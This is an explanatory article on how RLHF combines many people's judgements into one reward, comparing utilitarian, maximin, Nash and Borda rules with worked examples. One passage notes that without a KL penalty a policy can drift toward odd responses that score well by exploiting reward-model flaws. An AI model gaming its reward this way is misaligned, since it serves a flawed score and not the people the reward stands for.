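# Social choice rules for combining individual reward predictions into one training signal

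## How one reward comes to stand for many people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a score, and the language model then trains to score well. Training needs a single number for each response, called the training signal. People often disagree about which response is better, so their judgements have to be combined at some point to produce that number.

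One way to do this explicitly is to predict how much each person would approve of a response and then combine the predictions. The training signal could be, for example, the predictions' average, minimum or product, or a count based on how each person ranks the responses. All four rules come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, and they can favour different responses from the same predictions.

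### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human comparisons of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores each response to a prompt. Then they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. An early landmark was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has the same architecture and more than a hundred times as many parameters. RLHF has since become one part of a longer process in which developers also train models to imitate good examples and to solve problems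 whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, RLHF is now used largely for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, and one would expect people to differ on these.

Developers collect people's choices between two answers because comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer.

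Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model to turn choices into scores. Its assumption is that the chance that someone prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, given the prompt $x$, depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every response would not change the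 predicted choices.

The last step trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy $\pi$ should earn a high average reward without moving too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

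The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the difference counts. Reward models are imperfect, and without the penalty the policy can drift towards odd responses that score well because of a flaw in the reward model. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When $\tau$ is small, small differences in reward therefore produce large differences in behaviour.

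### One reward model, many people

The Bradley–Terry model makes sense if there is one true reward and each choice is a noisy measurement of it. That assumption is reasonable for the question about the South African president, but much less so when people want different things.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two cases from a dataset of summaries. In the first, the original post was about planning a road trip across the US. One summary asked whether to revisit childhood memories or go somewhere new, and the other also asked for the best route. The 22 votes split evenly between them. In the second, the post was about dating a married man, and all 22 votes went to the same summary. It would be strange to treat the even split as 22 imperfect judgments of the same fact.

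Yet a pooled reward model, a single reward model fitted to everyone's judgements without recording who made them, does treat it that way. Suppose ten people compare two responses, A and D, and each reliably chooses the one they like more. Seven choose D and three choose A. Write $d$ for the reward of D minus the reward of A. The fit then looks for the $d$ that maximises

$$7\log\sigma(d) + 3\log\sigma(-d),$$

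and the answer is the $d$ at which $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, or $d = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The result would be the same if all ten people were of one mind but wavered, each choosing D 70% of the time. It would also be the same if the seven barely noticed a difference and the three couldn't stand D. Who chose what, and how much they cared, has dropped out.

Policy training then uses that gap of 0.85. Suppose the starting model gives A and D equally often. With $\tau = 1$, the trained policy gives D more often than A by 7 to 3, which happens to match the split in opinion. With $\tau = 0.1$, the ratio is almost 4,800 to 1, and the three people who wanted A will practically never see it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a weak penalty can magnify what looked like a minor error in combining people's preferences.

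Fitting one reward model to many people's pooled judgements therefore settles their disagreements by a rule that nobody deliberately chose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. They proved that, under idealised conditions, pooled fitting ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

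Their motivating example is a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families, and when asked whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most say they would prefer something else. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which makes things slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college. An average of how much each student gains or loses would have favoured mentioning the grant, because it helps a few students a lot and bothers the rest only slightly, but the pooled comparisons don't record those amounts.

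Other decisions that look technical also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before they fit anything. In the example with ten people, the training data would then record only a win for D and omit the three dissenters. In the idealised case, this preprocessing replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. The choice of annotators matters too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors implicitly combine the contractors' preferences rather than society's.

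If anything, the arithmetic above makes pooled reward models look better than they are. In an ideal fit, the gap between the rewards for two answers would shrink as opinion approached an even split. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement, found that the reward models it tested instead predicted similar gaps for disputed pairs and for pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A policy trained on such scores gets about the same reward for taking a firm side in a dispute as for giving an answer that nearly everyone prefers.

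### Social choice theory and four ways to combine rewards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces work on the general problem to two 18th-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting systems. Condorcet wanted to settle each pair of options by majority vote, but he found that majorities can prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, which leaves no consistent ranking. Borda's method, which awards points by rank, always gives a consistent ranking, but the order of two options can change when voters move only a third.

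In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that trouble of this kind is unavoidable. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one collective ranking. Such a rule, he suggested, should

- work for any set of individual rankings,
- always return a complete and consistent ranking,
- put $x$ above $y$ if everyone does,
- rank $x$ against $y$ using only people's preferences between those two, and
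- not simply copy one person.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings meets all five conditions. One common response, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, is that rankings carry too little information. If the inputs are numbers that measure how well each person fares, and those numbers can be compared between people, some rules meet the analogous conditions.

In RLHF, a social welfare function is a rule that turns many people's rewards into one collective score or ranking. (Arrow's original social welfare functions took only rankings. Sen's extension to numbers is called a "social welfare functional".) Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, contrasts it with a social choice function, which selects only a winner. RLHF needs a social welfare function because the policy produces both good and bad responses during training, and each one has to get a score.

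d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, set out all four of the rules that matter here in one framework. Let $r_i(y)$ be the reward that person $i$ gives to response $y$, for some fixed prompt, and let there be $n$ people.

- The utilitarian rule scores a response by the average of the individual rewards. Economists usually write a sum, which gives the same order when the number of people is fixed.

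$$W_{\text{util}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y)$$

- The maximin rule scores a response by the lowest individual reward. Other names for it are "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls, and "egalitarian".

$$W_{\text{min}}(y) = \min_{i}\, r_i(y)$$

- The Nash rule scores a response by the product of the individual rewards, or by their geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product and gives the same order. It comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining.

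$$W_{\text{Nash}}(y) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(y)\Big)^{1/n}$$

- The Borda rule scores a response by how often people prefer it to the other candidate responses. With $m$ candidates and no ties, each person's favourite gets $m-1$ points, the next gets $m-2$, and the last gets none.

$$W_{\text{Borda}}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#\{\,y' : r_i(y) > r_i(y')\,\}$$

In the bargaining version of the Nash formula, each factor is a person's gain over some status quo, and the rule does not cover options that leave anyone at or below it. Multiplying rewards instead of gains implicitly sets the status quo at zero, so every reward has to be positive.

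### Ten people and four responses

The rules can disagree completely, even in a small example where ten people evaluate four responses to one prompt. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward of 0.5 means the same degree of approval from everyone. The example assumes this because comparisons alone, which determine only differences between rewards, cannot establish it. Seven people have identical rewards, two share a different set, and one has a third set.

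| | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from each of seven people | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.91 | D |
| Reward from each of two people | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 | B |
| Reward from one person | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | C |
| Utilitarian rule (average) | 0.700 | 0.655 | 0.485 | 0.662 | A |
| Maximin rule (lowest reward) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | C |
| Nash rule (geometric mean) | 0.580 | 0.631 | 0.484 | 0.438 | B |
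| Borda rule (points out of 30) | 17 | 15 | 7 | 21 | D |

The average for A is $(7 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.3 + 0.1)/10 = 0.70$. A wins even though it is nobody's favourite, because the seven like it almost as much as D and the other three dislike it somewhat less than they dislike D.

Under maximin, only the lowest reward in each column counts. Nobody's reward for C is below 0.45, but C is also the response the seven like least, and choosing it over A lowers each of their rewards by 0.4.

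B comes first under the Nash rule. The product of its ten rewards is $0.75^7 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.0100$, against about 0.0043 for A. A's high rewards from the seven do not make up for the 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 from the other three.

Borda uses only the order of each person's rewards. The seven rank the responses D, A, B, C, giving them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The two rank them B, C, A, D, and the last person ranks them C, B, A, D. D wins with $7 \times 3 = 21$ points, all from the seven. Their reward for D is only 0.01 higher than for A, but D gets one more point than A from each of them regardless of the size of the gap. A pooled reward model would also score D highest in the ideal case where each person always chose the response they liked more and every pair came up equally often.

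These numbers are contrived to make the rules disagree. If all ten people had the same favourite response, all four rules would rank it first. The choice of rule matters only where people disagree, and there it is hard to call any one answer neutral. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which three established voting rules return three different rankings.

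For these rules, the three people outside the group of seven are a minority because their rewards for the responses at issue differ from most other people's. They need not share a demographic trait such as age, income or religion, or agree with each other (two of them like B best and the third prefers C). In the Pell Grant example, the minority is also a demographic group, because family income drives the disagreement. Often a minority won't share such a trait, and someone in the minority on one prompt may well side with the majority on the next.

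## Predicting each person's reward before combining them

Pooled fitting settles disagreements by a rule that nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should choose one deliberately, using results developed in social choice theory since the 1950s. Their position paper offers arguments and sketches of training methods but no experiments. One of the sketched methods predicts each person's reward and then combines the predictions.

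### The case for choosing the rule openly

When people want different things, collecting more data measures their disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it. Combining their judgements would be a statistical problem, solvable with more data, if the disagreement were only noise around one true reward. Otherwise, someone still has to decide how much a minority of three counts against a majority of seven. For Conitzer and colleagues, this makes reward learning a collective decision, with the same questions as any election: who gets a say, what they judge, and how their judgements combine.

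Dai and Fleisig (2024) worked on the same problem at the same time in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* and divided it into two parts. A reward model has to generalise from the responses people have judged to unseen ones, and it has to combine different people's preferences. They argue that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with generalising, and that this is reasonable only if the people giving feedback don't meaningfully disagree.

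Conitzer and colleagues expect that with a principled choice of rule, the system will be fairer because it takes in the views of a broader group. They also expect more people to accept the result, and feedback on factual questions to be more accurate, because people with varied backgrounds are less likely to all miss the same thing.

Broader input makes a system fairer only if the rule gives the added people some weight. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example could all have given feedback and still lost. Broader input improves accuracy only if there is a right answer, and even then only under some rules. Averaging lets individual mistakes cancel, but under maximin one mistaken rater could make a correct response lose. Wider acceptance is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

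Conflicting feedback could make the system behave inconsistently. Naive methods of combining preferences can produce cycles like the ones Condorcet found, and combining yes-or-no judgements can produce contradictions. For example, most people may accept one claim and most may accept another, while most reject the two together. Conitzer and colleagues say that social choice theory, the source of these examples, also provides tools for preventing such results. In RLHF, the training signal cannot contain a cycle, because giving each response one number always yields a consistent ranking. But when majority preferences form a cycle, any such ranking overrules at least one majority.

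Arrow's theorem looks like a more serious obstacle. Conitzer and colleagues respond that one of his five conditions has to be dropped. That condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective order of $x$ and $y$ to depend only on people's preferences between those two. As they read the large literature that followed Arrow, rules that satisfy this condition give power to a dictator, a ruling clique or people with vetoes. Many established voting rules, including Borda's, violate it. Without this condition, the order of two language model responses can depend on which other responses developers happened to sample with them.

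Sen's solution, which uses comparable amounts instead of rankings, avoids this drawback because the average reward for a response depends only on the individual rewards for that response. The same is true of the minimum and the product.

### From a person's features to a training signal

Conitzer and colleagues call their proposal reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, or RLCHF. The version that uses Sen's solution, "RLCHF using evaluator features and aggregated ratings", has five steps.

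1. Developers collect feedback on responses and record some features of each person who gives it. The features of person $i$ form a vector $f_i$.
2. They train an individual reward model $\psi$. Given a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a feature vector $f_i$, it predicts the rating $\psi(x, f_i, y)$ that a person with those features would give.
3. They generate a large sample of feature vectors, $f_1, \dots, f_N$, that represents everyone the system will affect.
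4. For each response, they predict all $N$ ratings and combine them with a social welfare function $W$ that works on amounts, such as the average or the minimum:

$$\varrho(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\, \dots,\, \psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

5. They train the policy in the usual way, with $\varrho$ as its reward.

Instead of rating responses in the first step, people could compare them, rank them, approve or disapprove of them, give a range such as "between 7 and 9", or write a comment. A second model, probably a fine-tuned language model, would turn each person's feedback into a number for each response, and $\psi$ would learn from those numbers.

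The earlier table of ten people and four responses illustrates the fourth step. Its top three rows represent the predictions from $\psi$, and $W$ determines which response scores highest. Developers can change $W$ without new feedback or a new $\psi$, but they have to train the policy again.

An election doesn't need the prediction step because voters can rank every candidate on a short, fixed list. In RLHF, as Dai and Fleisig point out, the possible responses are endless, each person judges only a few of them, and only a few people judge any one response. The individual reward model predicts how each person would judge the responses they haven't seen.

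Sampling feature vectors, the third step, could also correct for an unrepresentative group of raters. Suppose low-income students make up 30% of the people who will use the admissions chatbot but only 5% of those who gave feedback. Developers can sample vectors so that 30% describe low-income students. Conitzer and colleagues hope that $\psi$ can simulate any rater, provided that the rater, the prompt and the responses come from the same distribution as the training data. However, the correction is most useful for groups that gave little feedback, and $\psi$ has the least training data for those groups.

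The choice of features may matter even more than the choice of rule, because $\psi$ can distinguish people only by their features. Suppose developers record age and income, and all ten people in the table have the same values for both. If $\psi$ learns from ratings by minimising squared error, its best prediction for each person is the group average: 0.70 for A, 0.655 for B, 0.485 for C and 0.662 for D. The social welfare function then receives ten identical sets of predictions, so all four rules put A first, and developers who chose maximin still get the utilitarian result. Whenever the features are purely demographic, the preferences of a minority that shares no demographic trait will be averaged away like this.

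The other version, "RLCHF using aggregated rankings", combines people's views before the reward model is trained. Each member of a jury ranks the same set of responses, a rule such as Borda's merges their rankings into one, and a single ordinary reward model learns from the merged rankings. This requires no features and no assumption that a reward of 0.5 means the same for everyone. However, every prompt needs a whole jury, people outside the jury have no influence, and the reward model never learns what any individual wanted. Maximin and the Nash rule can't be used because they need reward amounts, not just rankings.

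Conitzer and colleagues also sketch designs without reinforcement learning. In the most radical one, the system generates many candidate responses each time a user asks something, simulates a vote among representative raters, and returns the winning response.

### Ways to predict an individual reward

In principle, developers could train a separate reward model for each person, but nobody gives enough feedback for that. *PEBS* (2026), a study of adjusting reward models to individual raters, used 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 participants in the PRISM dataset, or about 19 per person. A model with billions of parameters learns very little about someone from 19 comparisons, so all the practical methods also use other people's feedback to predict each person's reward.

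One approach is to ask people to write down their opinions and give that text to the reward model along with the prompt and response. The model learns from everyone's data how opinions relate to ratings, so it can make predictions for a new person who has written only a paragraph. Bakker, Chadwick, Sheahan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained their models on participants' opinions as well as their ratings, then reranked candidate outputs by a measure of the group's welfare. Written opinions can distinguish between people of the same age and income. But a paragraph about taxes is probably little help in predicting how its writer wants a chatbot to discuss a bereavement, so a system that handles every topic would need much more writing from each person.

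Another approach assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own tastes, and infers who belongs to which. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this by expectation-maximisation, which starts with one reward model per group and alternates between two steps until the results settle. The first step assigns each person to the group whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable. Suppose someone made three choices, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, while another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.336 and 0.14, so the person joins the first model's group. The second step trains each reward model on the choices of its group's current members.

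In a test with 60 simulated raters, split evenly between two sets of preferences, the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The test was fairly easy because GPT-4 played the raters by following written instructions, and the researchers set the number of groups to two, the correct number. Real people's preferences don't divide as neatly. If the algorithm sorted the ten people in the earlier table into two groups, the person who likes C best would probably end up with the two who like B best, and that group's reward model would mostly reflect the preferences of those two.

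Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give each party its own reward function but let the parties share most of its structure. A party can be one person or an organised group, as long as its preferences persist from prompt to prompt. A language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. The reward for party $m$ is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant $C_0$ that is the same for everyone:

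$$R_m(x,y) = \theta_m^{\top}\phi(x,y) + C_0, \qquad \theta_m = U\alpha_m$$

Here $\theta_m$ holds party $m$'s $d$ weights. In the second equation, every party's weights are a mixture of the same $r$ basic directions, which are the columns of $U$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The parties therefore share a low-rank representation. The directions are learned from the data and may not correspond to anything with a name, but they might be qualities like brevity, warmth and caution, which each party values to a different degree. Only the $r$ numbers in $\alpha_m$ are specific to party $m$, so if $d$ is 4,000 and $r$ is 10, the method has to learn 10 such numbers for each party instead of 4,000.

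Zhong and colleagues proved a bound on the error in each party's estimated reward. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per party, so four times as many comparisons halve it. One part of the bound depends on the number of shared directions, and the other comes from having to estimate those directions. The second part grows with $d$ but becomes small when there are many parties, because they all contribute data to the estimate. A party that fitted its reward function alone would not get this reduction, and its error bound would depend on all $d$ dimensions.

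The theorem requires the parties to differ enough to reveal all the shared directions, and each party to supply many more comparisons than $d$. Language models typically represent text with thousands of numbers, so a PRISM participant with 19 comparisons has supplied far too few. The guarantee suits a few hundred organisations with large archives of feedback better than it suits individuals. Personalised reward models, which Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey, use the same idea to place each user in a shared low-dimensional space after a few choices, but this theorem doesn't cover them.

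A more recent approach, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), replaces most of the data with a conversation. It is based on the view that people often form preferences while judging something new. A person comments on a varied set of examples, and a language model guesses which features the person is going by and suggests others that might matter. The person replies, perhaps after changing their mind, and the system then asks about the example for which its prediction is least certain. The language model then serves as the individual reward model, using the whole conversation to judge new cases.

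### How accurate the predictions are

Blair, Larson and Law tested this system on two tasks. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid world behaved respectfully. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when either choice would harm someone. For comparison, the researchers also tested the system without the reflective part of the dialogue and trained small neural networks on up to 30 labelled examples per person. Guessing would score 50%.

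| Predictor | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

On respectful behaviour, where participants agreed less with each other, the shared network did no better than guessing, despite having 21 times as much data as each individual one. On the driving dilemmas, where they agreed more, the shared network did almost as well as the individual ones. When the networks were given images of the dilemmas, the shared one scored 77% and the individual ones 67%. Individual prediction therefore seems to help where people disagree, which is also where the choice of combining rule matters. The evidence is limited, however, because all the participants came from one university, the language model was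 GPT-3.5, and neither task involved a chatbot's responses. The dialogue also did worse on the driving dilemmas than a simple network for each person.

*PEBS* provides a baseline for predicting people's choices between chatbot responses. A pooled reward model with seven billion parameters correctly predicted 64% of the comparisons made by 278 PRISM participants whose data it had not trained on. A model with half a billion parameters scored only about three percentage points lower, so increasing model size alone may not improve accuracy much.

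Better knowledge of each person could close only part of the gap, because people also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores between 15 and 90 points apart. The researchers were searching for inconsistencies, so the 44 cases don't show how common they are. But a model that predicts a single rating for each response can't match both scores.

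A pooled model's overall accuracy can also hide low accuracy for a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the mix of their two simulated groups and measured how well a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers, it was right about 67% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the minority fell to 49%. At ten to one, it fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the majority was 72%. A policy trained on the ten-to-one model would tend to move away from what the minority wanted.

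### Why answers must stay linked to people

Zhong and colleagues give a small example of what pooling loses. Half of a population values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. B is the natural compromise because it gives everyone 0.5, while A and C each give half the population 0.

The pooled comparisons don't show this. For every pair of responses, the two halves of the population have opposite preferences of equal strength, so each response wins 50% of the time. A pooled reward model therefore gives all three responses the same score. In practice, chance variation in the data would make the scores differ slightly, and the policy might settle on A or C.

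If the data record which half each comparison came from, developers can estimate the two sets of rewards separately. Maximin then gives B a score of 0.5 and the others 0. So does the Nash rule, because $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$ and $\sqrt{1 \times 0} = 0$. The utilitarian rule still produces a tie, since all three responses average 0.5, and so does Borda. Separate estimates help here because maximin and the Nash rule depend on how rewards are spread across people.

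Developers can predict each person's reward without knowing names, as long as an arbitrary code links each person's answers. PRISM includes such a code, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping one.

### How many comparisons each person must give

A code for each person doesn't help if each person answers only once, because there are no other answers to link. Ge and colleagues worked out what developers can learn about a large population when each person answers very few questions. In their model, person $i$ has a vector $\theta_i$ of length one and values a response with feature vector $\phi$ at $\theta_i \cdot \phi$. The average reward for a response is then $\bar\theta \cdot \phi$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average of everyone's vectors, so knowing $\bar\theta$ is enough to apply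 the utilitarian rule.

One comparison per person is enough to find $\bar\theta$ up to scale. A comparison has a direction $q$, the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses, and a person says "yes" to it, meaning they prefer the first response, if $\theta_i \cdot q$ is positive. If one person were asked about every possible direction, the directions that got a "yes" would fill the half of the sphere centred on $\theta_i$. Their components perpendicular to $\theta_i$ would cancel, so their average would point along $\theta_i$. So if many people are each asked about one random direction, the average of the directions that get a "yes" is a multiple of $\bar\theta$.

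The same data can't be used to learn how divided people are. Suppose half the population has vectors close to some $\theta$ and the other half has vectors close to $-\theta$. Then every question gets a "yes" from half the people, so the direction of $\theta$ can't be inferred from the answers. A response in that direction pleases one half and displeases the other, while a response at right angles to it leaves everyone indifferent. This rules out any objective that must score these two responses differently. One example, which Ge and colleagues consider, is the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. The minimum and the product of people's rewards are two others.

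A second comparison from each person makes it possible to distinguish a polarised population from an indifferent one. In the two-party example, everyone now chooses between A and B, then between B and C. If people choose reliably, half of them pick A and then B, and the other half pick B and then C. If everyone were instead indifferent between all three responses and chose at random, each question would still split 50–50, but the four possible pairs of answers would be equally common. The two populations can therefore be told apart only by linking each person's two answers.

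Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person can identify the full distribution of the vectors $\theta_i$, which is enough for any social welfare function. A single graded question about whether someone strongly prefers one response can also identify this distribution.

The guarantee concerns what developers could learn from an unlimited number of people, and noisy answers mean they would need many people in practice. In the two-party example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that someone who values A at 1 and B at 0.5 picks A only 62% of the time. About 53% of people would then give two answers that lean the same way, towards A both times or towards C both times, compared with 50% in the indifferent population. Detecting a gap that small with any confidence would take roughly a thousand people. More comparisons from each person would reduce that number.

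Two answers also reveal the make-up of the population but little about any one member. That may be enough for the RLCHF design, since developers could draw vectors from the estimated distribution instead of the feature vectors that Conitzer and colleagues would draw.

All this assumes that rewards are linear in the features, that developers can construct a comparison in any direction, and that everyone's vector has the same length, so nobody can care more overall than anyone else. Halpern and colleagues show that without structure of this kind, one comparison per person isn't enough to determine even the average reward. Suppose a third of people prefer $y$ to $y'$ by 4 points and the other two-thirds prefer $y'$ by about 1.05 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response wins half the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, yet $y$ is ahead by 0.63 points on average.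 *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also includes a proof that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises work by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, who argue that choices between two responses can mix different groups' preferences so that they can't be separated. They recommend asking about three responses at a time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when people are forced to choose, an even split can come from lasting differences between them, from indifference they can't express, or from both. Developers could also record how long people take to answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, response times can indicate how strongly someone prefers one response, and collecting them requires no extra questions.

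## A common scale, and the point in training where the rule is applied

Suppose an individual reward model predicts 0.5 for one person and 0.3 for another. Maximin counts the second person as worse off, and under the average, a gain of 0.1 for one person cancels a loss of 0.1 for the other. Both rules rely on interpersonal comparability, meaning that the numbers measure the same thing on the same scale for everyone. The numbers in the table of ten people and four responses were assumed to be comparable in this way. Real individual reward models mostly learn from choices between responses, which provide very little evidence about whether different people's numbers are comparable.

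### What choices leave open

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences between rewards, so they don't determine anyone's zero point. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a constant can be added to the rewards without changing the fit, and that this constant may differ from prompt to prompt. With individual reward models, each person has a separate free constant on each prompt. Someone who enjoys all four responses in the table and someone who dislikes all four would make the same choices if the gaps between their rewards were the same. A model trained on those choices still has to output rewards, but their overall level comes from details such as the model's initial weights.

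The unit depends on an assumption about noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, the logistic curve corresponds to one distribution of random error in people's judgements, and the formula has no term for how much error each person makes. Suppose two people care equally about the difference between two responses, but one reads carefully and picks the better response 95% of the time, while the other skims and picks it 73% of the time. The fitted gap is about three points for the careful reader and one point for the skimmer, so the average counts the careful reader's preference three times as heavily. For someone who always picks the same response, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the gap the model learns depends on how long it trains and on any penalty on large values.

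Ratings contain more information than choices, but developers don't always keep it. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, participants rated their agreement with six statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers turned each person's six ratings into up to 15 pairwise comparisons, dropped the ties, and trained the reward model on the rest. A participant who gave two statements a 7 and a 6 therefore contributed the same comparison as one who gave them a 2 and a 1. The paper assumes comparable preferences "for simplicity". Keeping the ratings would have helped only partly, because one person may give a 6 where another who agrees just as strongly gives a 4.

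### Which changes each rule survives

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sen handled comparability by specifying when two sets of numbers contain the same information and requiring a rule to give the same ranking for both. For example, if only the gaps between a person's rewards are meaningful, adding a constant to all of that person's rewards should not change the ranking. The table shows which changes never alter each rule's ranking, provided all rewards stay positive.

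| Change to the rewards | Average | Maximin | Nash | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant for everyone | Same | Same | May change | Same |
| Add a different constant for each person | Same | May change | May change | Same |
| Multiply by the same positive number for everyone | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply by a different positive number for each person | May change | May change | Same | Same |
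| Apply the same increasing curve for everyone, such as cubing | May change | Same | May change | Same |

The average needs a common unit but no common zero. Maximin needs comparable levels, so that it is meaningful to say one person is worse off with A than another is with B. The Nash rule does not need a common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person or a fallback point from which to measure gains.

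People's choices don't allow any of these comparisons without further assumptions. If the Bradley–Terry model's assumption about noise holds and everyone's choices are equally noisy, the choices determine a common unit, which is enough for the average. Maximin and the Nash rule would still need some other way to set each person's zero point.

In the table of ten people, A won under the average, C under maximin, B under the Nash rule and D under Borda. The three kinds of change alter these results.

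Adding 1 to every reward changes the Nash choice from B to A, whose geometric mean is now 1.668 against 1.647 for B, because the rule depends on the ratios between rewards. The last person's rewards for B and A rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 1.3 and 1.1, so their ratio falls from 3 to about 1.2. As the added constant grows, the Nash ranking approaches that of the average. Zhong and colleagues must choose such a constant, $C_0$ in their reward formula, to keep every party's expected reward positive. No comparison can determine its value, yet they note that different values may lead to different welfare-maximising policies.

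Adding 0.4 to only the last person's rewards changes the maximin choice from C to B. That person's reward for B rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the lowest reward for B is now 0.5, from the other two people outside the majority. The lowest reward for C is still 0.45.

Multiplying the last person's rewards by ten changes the option with the highest average from A to B, which now scores 0.925 against A's 0.79. The result changes even though only one person in ten was rescaled and that person's preferences stayed the same. Borda chooses D every time, because none of these changes alters the order of anyone's rewards.

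These dependencies come close to defining the rules. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) considered rules that treat everyone alike, rank two options using only people's numbers for those two, and favour an option if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They proved that such a rule must be the utilitarian rule if its rankings stay the same whenever a different constant is added to each person's numbers and everyone's numbers are multiplied by the same positive factor. It must be leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next-lowest reward, if its rankings stay the same whenever a single increasing function is applied to everyone's numbers. The leximin result also requires that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking, and that the rule isn't the one that always favours the best-off.

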